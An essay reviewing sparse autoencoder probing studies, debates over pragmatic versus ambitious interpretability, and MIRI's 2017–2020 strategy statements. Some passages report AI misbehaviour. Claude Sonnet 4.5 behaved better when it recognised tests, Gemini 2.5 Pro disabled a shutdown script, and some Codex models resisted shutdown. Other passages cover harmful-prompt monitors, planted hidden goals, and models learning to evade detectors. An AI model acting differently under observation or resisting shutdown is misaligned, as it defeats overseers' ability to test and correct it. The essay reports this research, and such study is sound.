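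The one success came while the team was preparing the data. One of the best autoencoder features for separating the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that Alpaca contained questions, whereas every harmful example was an instruction. A detector could therefore have scored well by learning that questions are harmless. The team removed this and other differences in format before comparing the methods. They noted that this put autoencoders at a slight disadvantage, because the dense probe benefited from data that an autoencoder had helped to clean.

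The dense probe's near-perfect score also calls for some caution. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on a newer Gemma model scored 99.6 on malicious prompts like those it had trained on but 29.5 on HarmBench. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, and that a cut-off set on one dataset did not carry over to another. AUROC can't reveal the cut-off problem because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. The autoencoders still lost to the probes on the same data, but these findings weaken the team's other conclusion, that linear probes are already good enough for low-compute monitoring, unless developers recalibrate the probes for each new use.

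### The parallel study

One task is a narrow basis for evaluating a method. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the method on 113 classification datasets, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their study isn't wholly independent of the DeepMind report, because they have two authors in common and the main results come from the same family of models, layer and suite of autoencoders, though the researchers repeated the core experiments on a Llama model from Meta.

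They compared the methods under five conditions:

- standard conditions, with plenty of balanced data;
- data scarcity, with as few as two training examples;
- class imbalance, with as little as 5% of the data in one class;
- label noise, with up to half the training labels flipped;
- covariate shift, where the test examples differ from the training ones, for instance by being in French.

The baselines were logistic regression (the standard linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For most comparisons, the researchers used what they called a quiver of arrows. They imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on test data. They ran this once with only the baselines and again with autoencoder probes added. If the autoencoders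 were useful, adding them should improve the test results.

The second practitioner did no better. In standard conditions, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets based on validation data, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes didn't help when data was scarce or unbalanced either. With label noise and covariate shift, validation data was a poor guide to test performance, so the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. They also tested eight autoencoder designs from the previous two years and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant.

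In *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, Goodfire objects that recent evaluations may have underrated autoencoders because they relied mostly on clean labels and on test data much like the training data. Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in the answer. The objection has some force against results in standard conditions, but Kantamneni and colleagues also tested noisy labels and shifted data to give autoencoders a chance to show an advantage.

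### How strong baselines removed the early successes

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who led the study, wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for autoencoders had "initially tricked" them several times. They gave three cases.

In the first, autoencoder probes seemed to perform best on some very noisy datasets. But the researchers had taken the best score on the test data, which a practitioner wouldn't have. When they used validation scores to choose a method instead, they couldn't predict which would do best, so the earlier results were probably luck.

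In the second, an autoencoder feature showed that the AI text in a dataset of human and AI writing more often ended in a full stop. Nanda suggested running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at the tokens it scored highest. These were also punctuation, so it seems the pattern could have been found without an autoencoder, contrary to first impressions.

The third case concerns an earlier result from Anthropic, where researchers had found that autoencoder probes were slightly better at detecting the misuse of biology. They had used each feature's highest value across the whole prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved the baseline in a comparable way, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the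 share fell to 8.7%.

Only the second and third cases involve a weak baseline. The first is an error in choosing between methods, which a stronger baseline alone would not have fixed. Both researchers say they wanted autoencoders to win, which gave them a reason to stop at the first good result, but they kept testing.

### Marks's objection

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued on X, and then in the comments under the report, that sparse probes did not test whether autoencoders give a complete decomposition into crisp concepts. He said that even a perfect autoencoder might not have produced sparse probes that generalised much better than dense ones.

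A little algebra makes the objection clearer. Suppose that the autoencoder is perfect, so that h is exactly the sum of its active features f_i times their directions d_i, leaving out the constant. Then the dense probe's score is

w · h = Σ (w · d_i) × f_i

The dense probe is a weighted sum over every feature in the dictionary, whereas a 20-sparse probe can use only 20 of them. If the labellers' idea of harmful intent draws on 200 of the model's concepts, the sparse probe has to leave out 180 of them, however well defined they are. The sparse probe has an advantage only if the idea depends on a few concepts, which even a perfect autoencoder can't guarantee.

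A reader made a related point. The model might have no concept of harmful intent but have one of "schmarmful" intent, which agrees with the human concept 98% of the time. An autoencoder that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still lose a comparison scored on the human concept. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it was about to refuse.

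According to Marks, the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He thought the arguments for this were already weak, and Smith and colleagues nearly conceded this in their report. One explanation they listed for the result was that harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few concepts, and they wrote that they were now much less sure that even an optimal autoencoder should win. Their other explanations were faults in the autoencoders, which might have learned blurred concepts, missed some altogether, or stored the spurious patterns just as neatly as the real ones.

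### What a defeat counts against

Marks also argued that some of the cases where autoencoders did worse than other methods should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, not only in autoencoders. In a later post, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he defined interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. A linear probe that outputs "harmful" or "harmless" without anyone examining it doesn't qualify. If such a probe outperforms autoencoders, the task didn't need human understanding. He sorted the evidence roughly as follows.

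| Finding | What it mainly counts against |
|---|---|
| Autoencoders rebuild activations poorly, or their features are blurred | Autoencoders |
| Searching the training data by meaning rivals autoencoders at uncovering a model's hidden aim | Interpretability in general |
| Linear probes, when people inspect them, also expose flaws in a dataset | Autoencoders, since the credit passes to another interpretability technique |
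| A probe that works only as a classifier beats autoencoders | Interpretability in general |

By this reasoning, the main DeepMind result belongs in the last row, and the team's public conclusion, which was mostly about autoencoders, was too narrow. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the report, replied that he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and had moved most of his work elsewhere. He still thought autoencoders were underperforming relative to what the field had invested in them.

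Marks had himself worked on a technique for training a classifier on biased data, in this case biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The technique finds the internal features related to gender and removes them, so that the classifier learns the profession without needing counterexamples such as a biography of a male nurse. Marks thought interpretability was much better suited to this kind of problem, where the data can't separate the right pattern from the wrong one, than to detecting harmful prompts. But in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he reported that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier worked about as well. He was now worried that his technique was just "fancy token deletion". So his proposed alternative had the same trouble with baselines, which doesn't refute his argument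 but makes it harder to name a task where interpretability would beat simpler methods.

### Nanda's and Rajamanoharan's replies

Nanda thought the experiment did test the first two hopes, because autoencoders that produced a complete, crisp decomposition should have done better. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the dense probe's, but the gap was large enough that he suspected the features weren't the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the autoencoders were bad at finding it. He also argued that if usefulness is what justifies autoencoders, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

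He also acknowledged that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment, and he agreed that the tasks could have been much better chosen.

Rajamanoharan accepted much of what Marks said. He compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which group data without labels. They can give a useful first impression but sometimes draw boundaries in odd places. Once someone has a specific hypothesis, a method trained on labels will probably test it better. He doubted that autoencoders would reveal the model's true units of thought, and thought it unclear whether they were more useful for generating hypotheses than techniques that need no access to a model's internals.

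Marks then conceded that many people had been excited by enumerative safety, and that autoencoders had fallen short of their expectations. He had never expected that much. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and partial interpretability should be useful already.

Nanda's practical argument is hard to dispute. Anyone who wants to detect harmful prompts should start with a linear probe. His other argument depends on harmful intent being a simple combination of the model's concepts, which neither he nor the report established. Marks therefore has the stronger argument about the sparse probes, though his objection doesn't apply to everything in the two studies.

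### Which hopes the experiments tested

The hope for a complete decomposition has failed for current autoencoders. The best test of it was the dense probe on rebuilt activations. If an autoencoder were complete, ĥ would equal h and the probe would lose no performance, however many concepts harmful intent involved. The probe lost 0.048 out of distribution. Researchers already knew that autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, but this result shows that the missing part mattered for a safety task when conditions changed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives stronger evidence from artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

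The evidence on crispness is more mixed. Harmful intent was a poor test case because people disagree about where its boundaries lie. A better one comes from the parallel study, where a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" separated English sentences containing the phrase from others with an AUC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Either the label was wrong or the autoencoder had split one concept by language, and both would mislead someone relying on the label.

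The labels or the encoder may account for some of the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian topics almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes another negative result DeepMind had cited, on steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. In its experiments, autoencoders came close to a standard fine-tuning method when researchers used labelled data to select and name the features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) includes a small artificial example in which some concepts appeared together only in the test data. Autoencoders and linear probes both failed on it, but sparse coding, which searches afresh for the best few features for each input instead of using a fixed encoder, recovered all the concepts. This result comes from a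 toy problem, and it supports the idea of a dictionary of concepts more than it supports the tools now used to build one.

Sparse probing may also be an imprecise measure of crispness. In the *Sanity Checks* study, autoencoders with partly random features or activation patterns scored 0.69 on it, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. If partly random autoencoders do nearly as well, a good score is weak evidence that the features are real concepts.

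Marks accepted that the contest would be fair if people used their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe could use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this on three tasks, using OpenAI's o1 model to rank the eight most informative features by relevance. Removing the less relevant ones raised out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but this made up for only a small part of the drop, and all eight seemed necessary on the third task. The test was small and a model judged relevance, so a better test of his proposal is still possible.

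The DeepMind team picked the concept before it started, so the experiment did not test discovery, as Nanda himself said. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) centrally argues that the disappointing results come from tasks where researchers supply the concept, whereas discovery means finding one they had not specified. The feature for question marks is a small example of discovery, since nobody had asked whether the harmless prompts contained more questions.

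This is weak support, because the parallel study found similar flaws with ordinary probes. Kantamneni and Engels thought autoencoders still had advantages here, because existing software made the search much easier and a probe, which shows only the strongest pattern in a dataset, could miss a flaw that was second or third in importance. They suggested a benchmark in which people have to do a lot of this searching in a short time. That would test the hope that the March 2025 experiment left open, if some competitors had only linear probes and a search engine.

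## Deciding how far a failure should move you: DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues attributed their move away from sparse autoencoders to "this and parallel work", not to a single experiment in which a linear probe did better. By December 2025 the same team had given up a much larger goal, the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it again cited lessons from many projects instead of one decisive result. To judge a decision like that, a reader has to weigh together disappointing results that are each weak evidence on their own.

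### Adding up failures

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new method is a major advance. Even a major advance may lose to a simple baseline on a particular task, say half the time. A method that is not a major advance will lose more often, say 90% of the time. After one loss, Bayes' rule gives

P(advance | loss) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 19%

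A fall from 30% to 19% is a reason to worry but hardly a reason to close a research programme. The effect of further losses is easier to calculate using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each loss multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The table shows the results for three people who start with different opinions.

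| Separate losses | Started at 5% | Started at 30% | Started at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 19% | 56% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 42% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 4% | 18% |

Four losses take the middle person from 30% to 4%, but only if each loss is separate evidence. If all four experiments used the same badly trained autoencoders, then once the first had failed, the other three would be bound to fail too, even if the method was good in principle. Those three losses would add no evidence, so the middle person should stay at 19%, the estimate after one loss.

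Losses tend to occur together when a method is bad, and it is fine to count them in that case. But they could also occur together if the method were good, because the tests shared a bug, model or dataset, so this needs to be checked.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the quality of the test. Sam Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost to a dense probe. If a major advance would lose 80% of the time, one loss lowers the middle person's estimate only from 30% to 28%, and four separate losses lower it only to 21%.

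Wins count for more than losses in this example. A major advance beats the baseline half the time and a lesser method only a tenth of the time, so one real win multiplies the odds that a method is a major advance by five, which cancels nearly three losses. This is why it mattered so much that several early successes for autoencoders disappeared when researchers improved the baselines.

### How independent the real failures were

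The study of 113 classification datasets should count as about one failure, because the researchers used mostly the same suite of autoencoders throughout. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they wanted to provide "a single rigorous data point". Counting the study as 113 failures would push anyone's estimate to practically zero. It also overlaps with the DeepMind experiment in authors, model family and layer, so poor autoencoders for that layer would have hurt both. The tests on a Llama model and DeepMind's retraining on chat data make poor autoencoders a less likely explanation for the failures without ruling it out, so the two studies together should count for somewhat more than one failure.

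Anthropic supplied a more independent case. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. An Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on two prompts, one implying a test and the other real use. Subtracting the difference while the model ran raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%. Autoencoders did not beat this very simple method, although the DeepMind researchers say that in 2024 they would have expected autoencoders to help with an abstract concept like this one.

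The people, model and task were all different here, so the result is a good candidate for a separate loss. However, the DeepMind post gives no figures for the comparison with autoencoders. The team also notes that the subtracted direction might contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so cause some of the 8% itself, though they doubt this happened.

The team also mentions poor results on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. In one more favourable result, autoencoders seemed better than other methods at spotting personal information in text, though they did worse when the data was only in English.

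The losses may still share one cause, because in every case the researchers had named the concept in advance, so none of them tested discovery. The team still calls autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery and credits them with showing, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. It seems fair to count two or three separate losses, and on the invented numbers that would move someone from 30% to about 7% to 12%. That person should expect little from autoencoders on concepts named in advance and keep a more open mind about discovery.

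### What the team gave up

The team's earlier aim was to work back from a network's internal numbers to a nearly complete account of how it computes its answers. In the December post it gave several reasons why this still felt far out of reach:

- networks pack many concepts into overlapping directions, and may spread a single one across several layers;
- newer models reason at length, use tools and act over many turns, so there is far more to explain;
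- when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which muddies the experiment;
- models built to be understandable from the start show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

Autoencoders were supposed to help with the overlapping directions, but they still have reconstruction error. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, which suggests that the error contains real concepts and not just noise.

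The new approach starts from what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they notice a test. Researchers then choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models, such as suppressing that behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. According to the post, a proxy is good if succeeding at it would make you believe you had moved closer to the North Star. A task is therefore useless if a bad method would pass it as often as a good one.

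The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

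### The admission about 2024

The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work on autoencoders. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. Several new designs did better on this measure. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but the researchers could not say how much error was tolerable or what a somewhat better autoencoder could do that a worse one could not. In his talk about the change, Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

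This is more useful than a general apology because it identifies a mistake that other people can look for in their own work. It is also more convincing than most claims about what might have been, because anyone can see that a few months of testing autoencoders on tasks settled more than the preceding months of improving their reconstruction. Nobody can check whether the team would have gone faster with proxy tasks.

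The team said it could not rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment, and that it was not calling for reverse-engineering to stop. It responded to the objection that it was just giving up by saying that "in a strictly technical sense" it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but that it felt great about its actual goal of making advanced AI go well.

### One decision, several conclusions

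Readers can easily take the post as a single verdict. It contains at least three, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

The best-supported claim is that sparse autoencoders have disappointed. The team moved away from them because they did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them, but a few people could still be getting good results with them.

The failures of autoencoders are much weaker evidence that complete reverse-engineering is out of reach. They lower its chances only to the extent that it depended on autoencoders, and better methods might overcome the other obstacles on the list. Saying that it won't arrive soon enough is also a different claim from saying that it never will. Wiblin, introducing his interview with Nanda in July 2025, wrote that the barriers were too great for deep and reliable understanding to arrive before competition pushed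 companies to deploy human-level AI. Someone who expects that deployment to be 30 years away could accept every experimental result and still reject that conclusion.

The December post gives substantial weight to advanced AI arriving within two to five years. Its writers say they would favour tight feedback even if it were 20 years away, because they think research with feedback makes more progress per unit of effort.

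The advice that other researchers should also change course needs the most additional support. A low chance of success is not enough reason to switch, because a project with a 4% chance has a higher expected value than one with a 60% chance if its success would be more than 15 times as valuable. The summary of Wiblin's interview describes Nanda's move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That could be a sound choice for him but a poor one for the whole field to make.

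The answer depends on how many people are already working on each approach. The team thinks most of the field prefers curiosity-driven research, but admits it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Its recommendation to others therefore depends partly on numbers it doesn't have.

### Would this reasoning have funded Newton?

Richard Ngo, who later wrote the retrospective *What just happened?*, objected in the comments to the way the team reasons. He expected that asking about theories of change, comparative advantage and payoff within ten years would steer people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have said how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Accepting only projects whose payoff can be explained would have ruled out the work of both. The damage would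 also be hard to notice, because each researcher who chose a safer project would have a good reason.

Ngo thought much of AI safety had already gone this way. He distinguished scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering work, which makes models somewhat safer, and from work that mainly persuades politicians. He saw ambitious interpretability as scientific, and feared that pragmatic interpretability would aim at engineering but end up as persuasion. For example, stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested could help researchers fix the model, or it could just give them better evidence to show decision-makers.

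Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March report, replied that Ngo was assuming something many people reject. In Shah's view, most progress comes from incremental work, and methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. He later argued that if the outcome is really uncertain, many ordinary improvements should be able to change it. Ngo had put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, so Shah found it odd that he expected so little from engineering.

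Ngo said he regretted using the term "marginalist" and suggesting that everyone had given up, and he added a note that most of his comment was not primarily about Nanda or pragmatic interpretability. But he kept his main position that people have to attempt something principled for their contribution to be robustly positive. He counted interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that met this standard.

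Shah argues more convincingly about whether incremental work is worth doing, since Ngo gave little reason to think its effects cancel out. But the worry about displacement would hold even if every pragmatic project were useful. The team partly conceded this, writing that ideally some fraction of the field should follow curiosity and that its own members disagree about how much to prioritise such work. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger, so a taste for deep questions doesn't guarantee good results either.

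David Bau, whose lab studies how language models represent knowledge, used the history of the telescope to argue for curiosity. In his 2025 essay *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau recalled that the glassmakers of Murano had learned to make spectacle lenses by 1600, which was practical and enormously valuable work. Galileo used Murano glass for his telescope and impressed the Venetian senators by showing them distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no practical use, and found moons around Jupiter.

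A reader objected that Galileo was pursuing the great scientific dispute of his day, not idly looking around, and Bau agreed and revised the passage. The revised story is closer to DeepMind's position than Bau may have intended, because Galileo's telescope had already passed a test on ships that anyone could check, and he had a definite question in mind when he looked up. It is also a success story, and people rarely tell the stories of curious people who found nothing.

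The DeepMind post contains a better example for Bau's side. The work on Sonnet 4.5, its leading illustration of proxy tasks, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey's team usually explores freely and uses objective tasks only as a final check. Its project on the "assistant" character that models adopt ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced anything testable. The DeepMind researchers answer that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so other people should not expect the same results. That is plausible, but the post's best example supports checking insights against a task more than starting from one.

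### The case for full understanding

Within a week of the DeepMind post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a network completely would have two advantages over finding tricks that work.

The first is diagnosis. A programmer can look for a fault by making the program print a few values, or by using a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would similarly help when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model might be scheming or might just be well behaved.

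The second advantage is that an explanation may carry over to future systems. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. One commenter added that training a model against a simple detector gives it an incentive to hide what the detector looks for, and hoped that deeper understanding would be harder to evade.

Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace parts of a network with their explanation of those parts and measure how much worse the network performs. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. As an example of progress, he said that a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour in a small model used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words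 and have 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviours of about the same complexity with roughly half a dozen channels and neurons.

The comparison favours Gao, as he partly acknowledges. The 2022 researchers studied an existing model, while his team trained new ones designed to have few connections. He thinks the technique could be extended to existing models but has not shown this, and he concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

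A commenter pressed Gao on what full understanding would mean. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. If the aim is to answer any particular question correctly, the person still has to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If strong but incomplete evidence is enough, the goal is a pragmatic one with a more exciting name. Gao's post doesn't define full understanding in a way that avoids these problems. But the commenter liked most of the ambitious projects, and thought many of them more likely than pragmatic work to stay useful as AI changes. So both sides could support much the same research while disagreeing about what to call its goal.

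Another critic worries that once researchers agree to compete on tasks, only projects that beat a baseline will survive, and nobody will separately ask what they taught anyone about the model. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that work on model internals takes more resources than testing a model from outside, yet people judge it against methods that don't need them. The DeepMind team has a partial answer, since it accepts understanding as a goal and gives examples of tasks that test it. In one, researchers tried to discover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. But the critic is worried about what reviewers and managers will reward, and a well-designed example doesn't settle that.

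### What the 2026 results add

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. The best design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, compared with 7–9% for the others. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three still found almost none. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs found mainly the most common ones. Autoencoders could therefore miss a hidden goal or a plan to deceive, since a model may represent such things rarely.

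The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. An autoencoder that has learned a model's real concepts should do much better than these handicapped versions. The gap was small on other standard measures besides sparse probing:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately an AI judge can predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
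| Causal editing, such as changing a city's country and nothing else | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variation in the activations accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |

This supports the team's admission about 2024 more strongly than anything in its own post, because the last row measures much the same thing the team spent those months trying to improve.

The result is less damaging to the autoencoders than the table suggests. The best handicapped version could still move its feature directions up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, which left it room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the causal editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. They present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

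Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with more understandable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and ranked them on both qualities. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.30, which means that if you pick two autoencoders at random, the more understandable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. The relation was clearest for autoencoders with few active features and disappeared for those with many.

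The researchers then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about its next word. Steering scores rose by about 52% on average compared with the best previous selection method, and their correlation with understandability fell to roughly zero. So a feature that people find easy to label does not necessarily control the model, and researchers who want control have to test for it directly, as the December post advises.

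But the same finding makes the earlier steering failures less independent. If researchers had been picking the wrong features, several of those failures may share one cause, which lies more in how people used autoencoders than in the autoencoders themselves. Wang and colleagues measured their gain against another way of choosing autoencoder features, so the gain doesn't show that autoencoders now beat simpler steering methods.

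Anthropic's direction is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with a general retreat. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, presented overlapping concepts as the problem to solve first, because the larger ambitions depended on solving it. Two and a half years later, the DeepMind team still listed that problem first among its reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering was out of reach. Yet Anthropic had meanwhile developed circuit tracing, which follows a model's intermediate steps from input to output. Gao counts it as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on frontier models, and the DeepMind post recommends its output as a standard tool for anyone who can already produce it.

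## Reading a verdict when much of the work is unpublished: MIRI's strategy statements

Nobody outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) can repeat the research its leaders gave up on in 2020, because they kept it private, whereas anyone who doubts the DeepMind team's verdict on sparse autoencoders can train some and repeat the tests. Outsiders have to rely on a series of strategy statements, which are easy to misread because MIRI had two lines of research and lost faith in them at different times and for different reasons.

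### Agent foundations

MIRI's older line of research is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, on which it published its first agenda in 2014. One part is decision theory, which asks what a reasoner should choose in awkward cases, such as when another program can read its code and predict its choice. Another is logical uncertainty, which asks how confident a reasoner should be about a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to check, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7. Embedded agency covers the difficulties a reasoner faces when it is part of the world it reasons about. A Go program reasons about a board that it isn't part of, but a machine acting in the real world is smaller than its surroundings, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other.

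Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the purpose of this mathematics "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect the mathematics to tell engineers how to build a safe AI. Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused him at age ten (if 8 plus infinity is infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides?) and had also confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could learn the concepts that later mathematicians had sorted out. He thought that ideas such as "optimisation", and "aiming" an AI at a task, were still confused in the same way. His main example of progress was logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. A few years earlier, he and his colleagues could not have written down a theory of how to do that even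 in principle.

### The programme that began in 2017

The other line began in 2017, which MIRI called a big transitional year because its new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. The ideas came from Soares, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and researcher Benya Fallenstein. They wanted to test their intuitions quickly by building software.

MIRI's most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps that produces almost all of today's AI. The researchers hoped to find a basis for optimisation that was as widely applicable but transparent from the start. They also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent in themselves, and to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet set up on a computer. Much of the code was in Haskell, a language that suits programmers who like to reason mathematically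 about their programs. MIRI had previously been able to use only a rare kind of mathematician, but Soares thought the new work could also use good engineers.

He warned that most outsiders would see no practical use in it, and that the new algorithms wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. But he wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it might eventually open the way to attacking every basic alignment problem. Since he withheld the technical details, outsiders can compare the later verdict mainly with these forecasts.

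### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In the same post, Soares announced that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared harmless insights to interval arithmetic, which makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster by returning a guaranteed range instead of a single rounded number. Others might be more like probability theory, which is not enough by itself to make a computer recognise a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning. He thought it very hard to tell beforehand which kind a result would be.

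Soares also wrote that many of the researchers shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and that they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Finally, he doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations, and Soares thought most scientists could safely wait for the equations.

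He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get feedback from other scientists, help researchers elsewhere and show donors that its work deserved support. He planned to offset the damage to recruitment, was not very worried about giving outside researchers less help, and expected to face most of the other drawbacks in full. Overall, he predicted that secrecy would speed up the research significantly.

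Soares said he was only trying to convey what he believed, not to persuade any rational person to believe it. The reasons are sensible enough, but only people inside MIRI could see whether the closed retreats improved the ideas or only increased their number.

### What "largely failed" refers to

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new programme but disappointment with its concrete results. A year later, Soares concluded that the project had "largely failed". The surrounding texts show that this was not MIRI's verdict on agent foundations, although many people take it that way.

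| Date | What MIRI's people wrote | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Soares: embedded agency problems "continue to be a major focus" alongside the new directions | Two lines of work running at once |
| December 2020 | Soares, in MIRI's update: "That project has, at this point, largely failed" | Non-public research, described in the sentences just before, on foundations that do not rely on gradient descent |
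| December 2020 | MIRI, summarising the update on LessWrong: the "new research directions" begun in 2017 have largely failed | The 2017 programme, by name |
| January 2024 | Malo Bourgon: in 2021–2022 MIRI gave smaller-scale support to "our Agent Foundations and our 2017-initiated research programs" | Two programmes, both still alive after the verdict |

The 2020 update also has a separate part on public work, which praises two new theories from outside the failed project. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

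The mistake is understandable, because Soares called the failed project an attempt at new "foundations for alignable AI", which sounds a lot like agent foundations. In 2018 he had also written that the new programme approached the same sort of problem from new angles, and that anyone unexcited by logical induction probably wouldn't like it either. If "agent foundations" means any attempt at a fundamental understanding of agency, the 2017 programme was part of it. So it is fair to say that MIRI gave up one approach to foundational questions in 2020, but wrong to say that it had found decision theory or logical uncertainty to be a dead end.

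By "failed", Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts there. He was reporting their expectations, not the result of a test, and many at MIRI, Soares included, still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some staff left and others stayed to try to rescue the work. Nine days later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the project as having made less concrete progress than expected. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought the project was in trouble, but would not have known that its founders were leaving it.

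The project's leaders had wanted it to work, so their admission gives an outsider strong evidence that it fell far short. It is much weaker evidence about whether the idea could work, since Soares could not tell why the project had failed.

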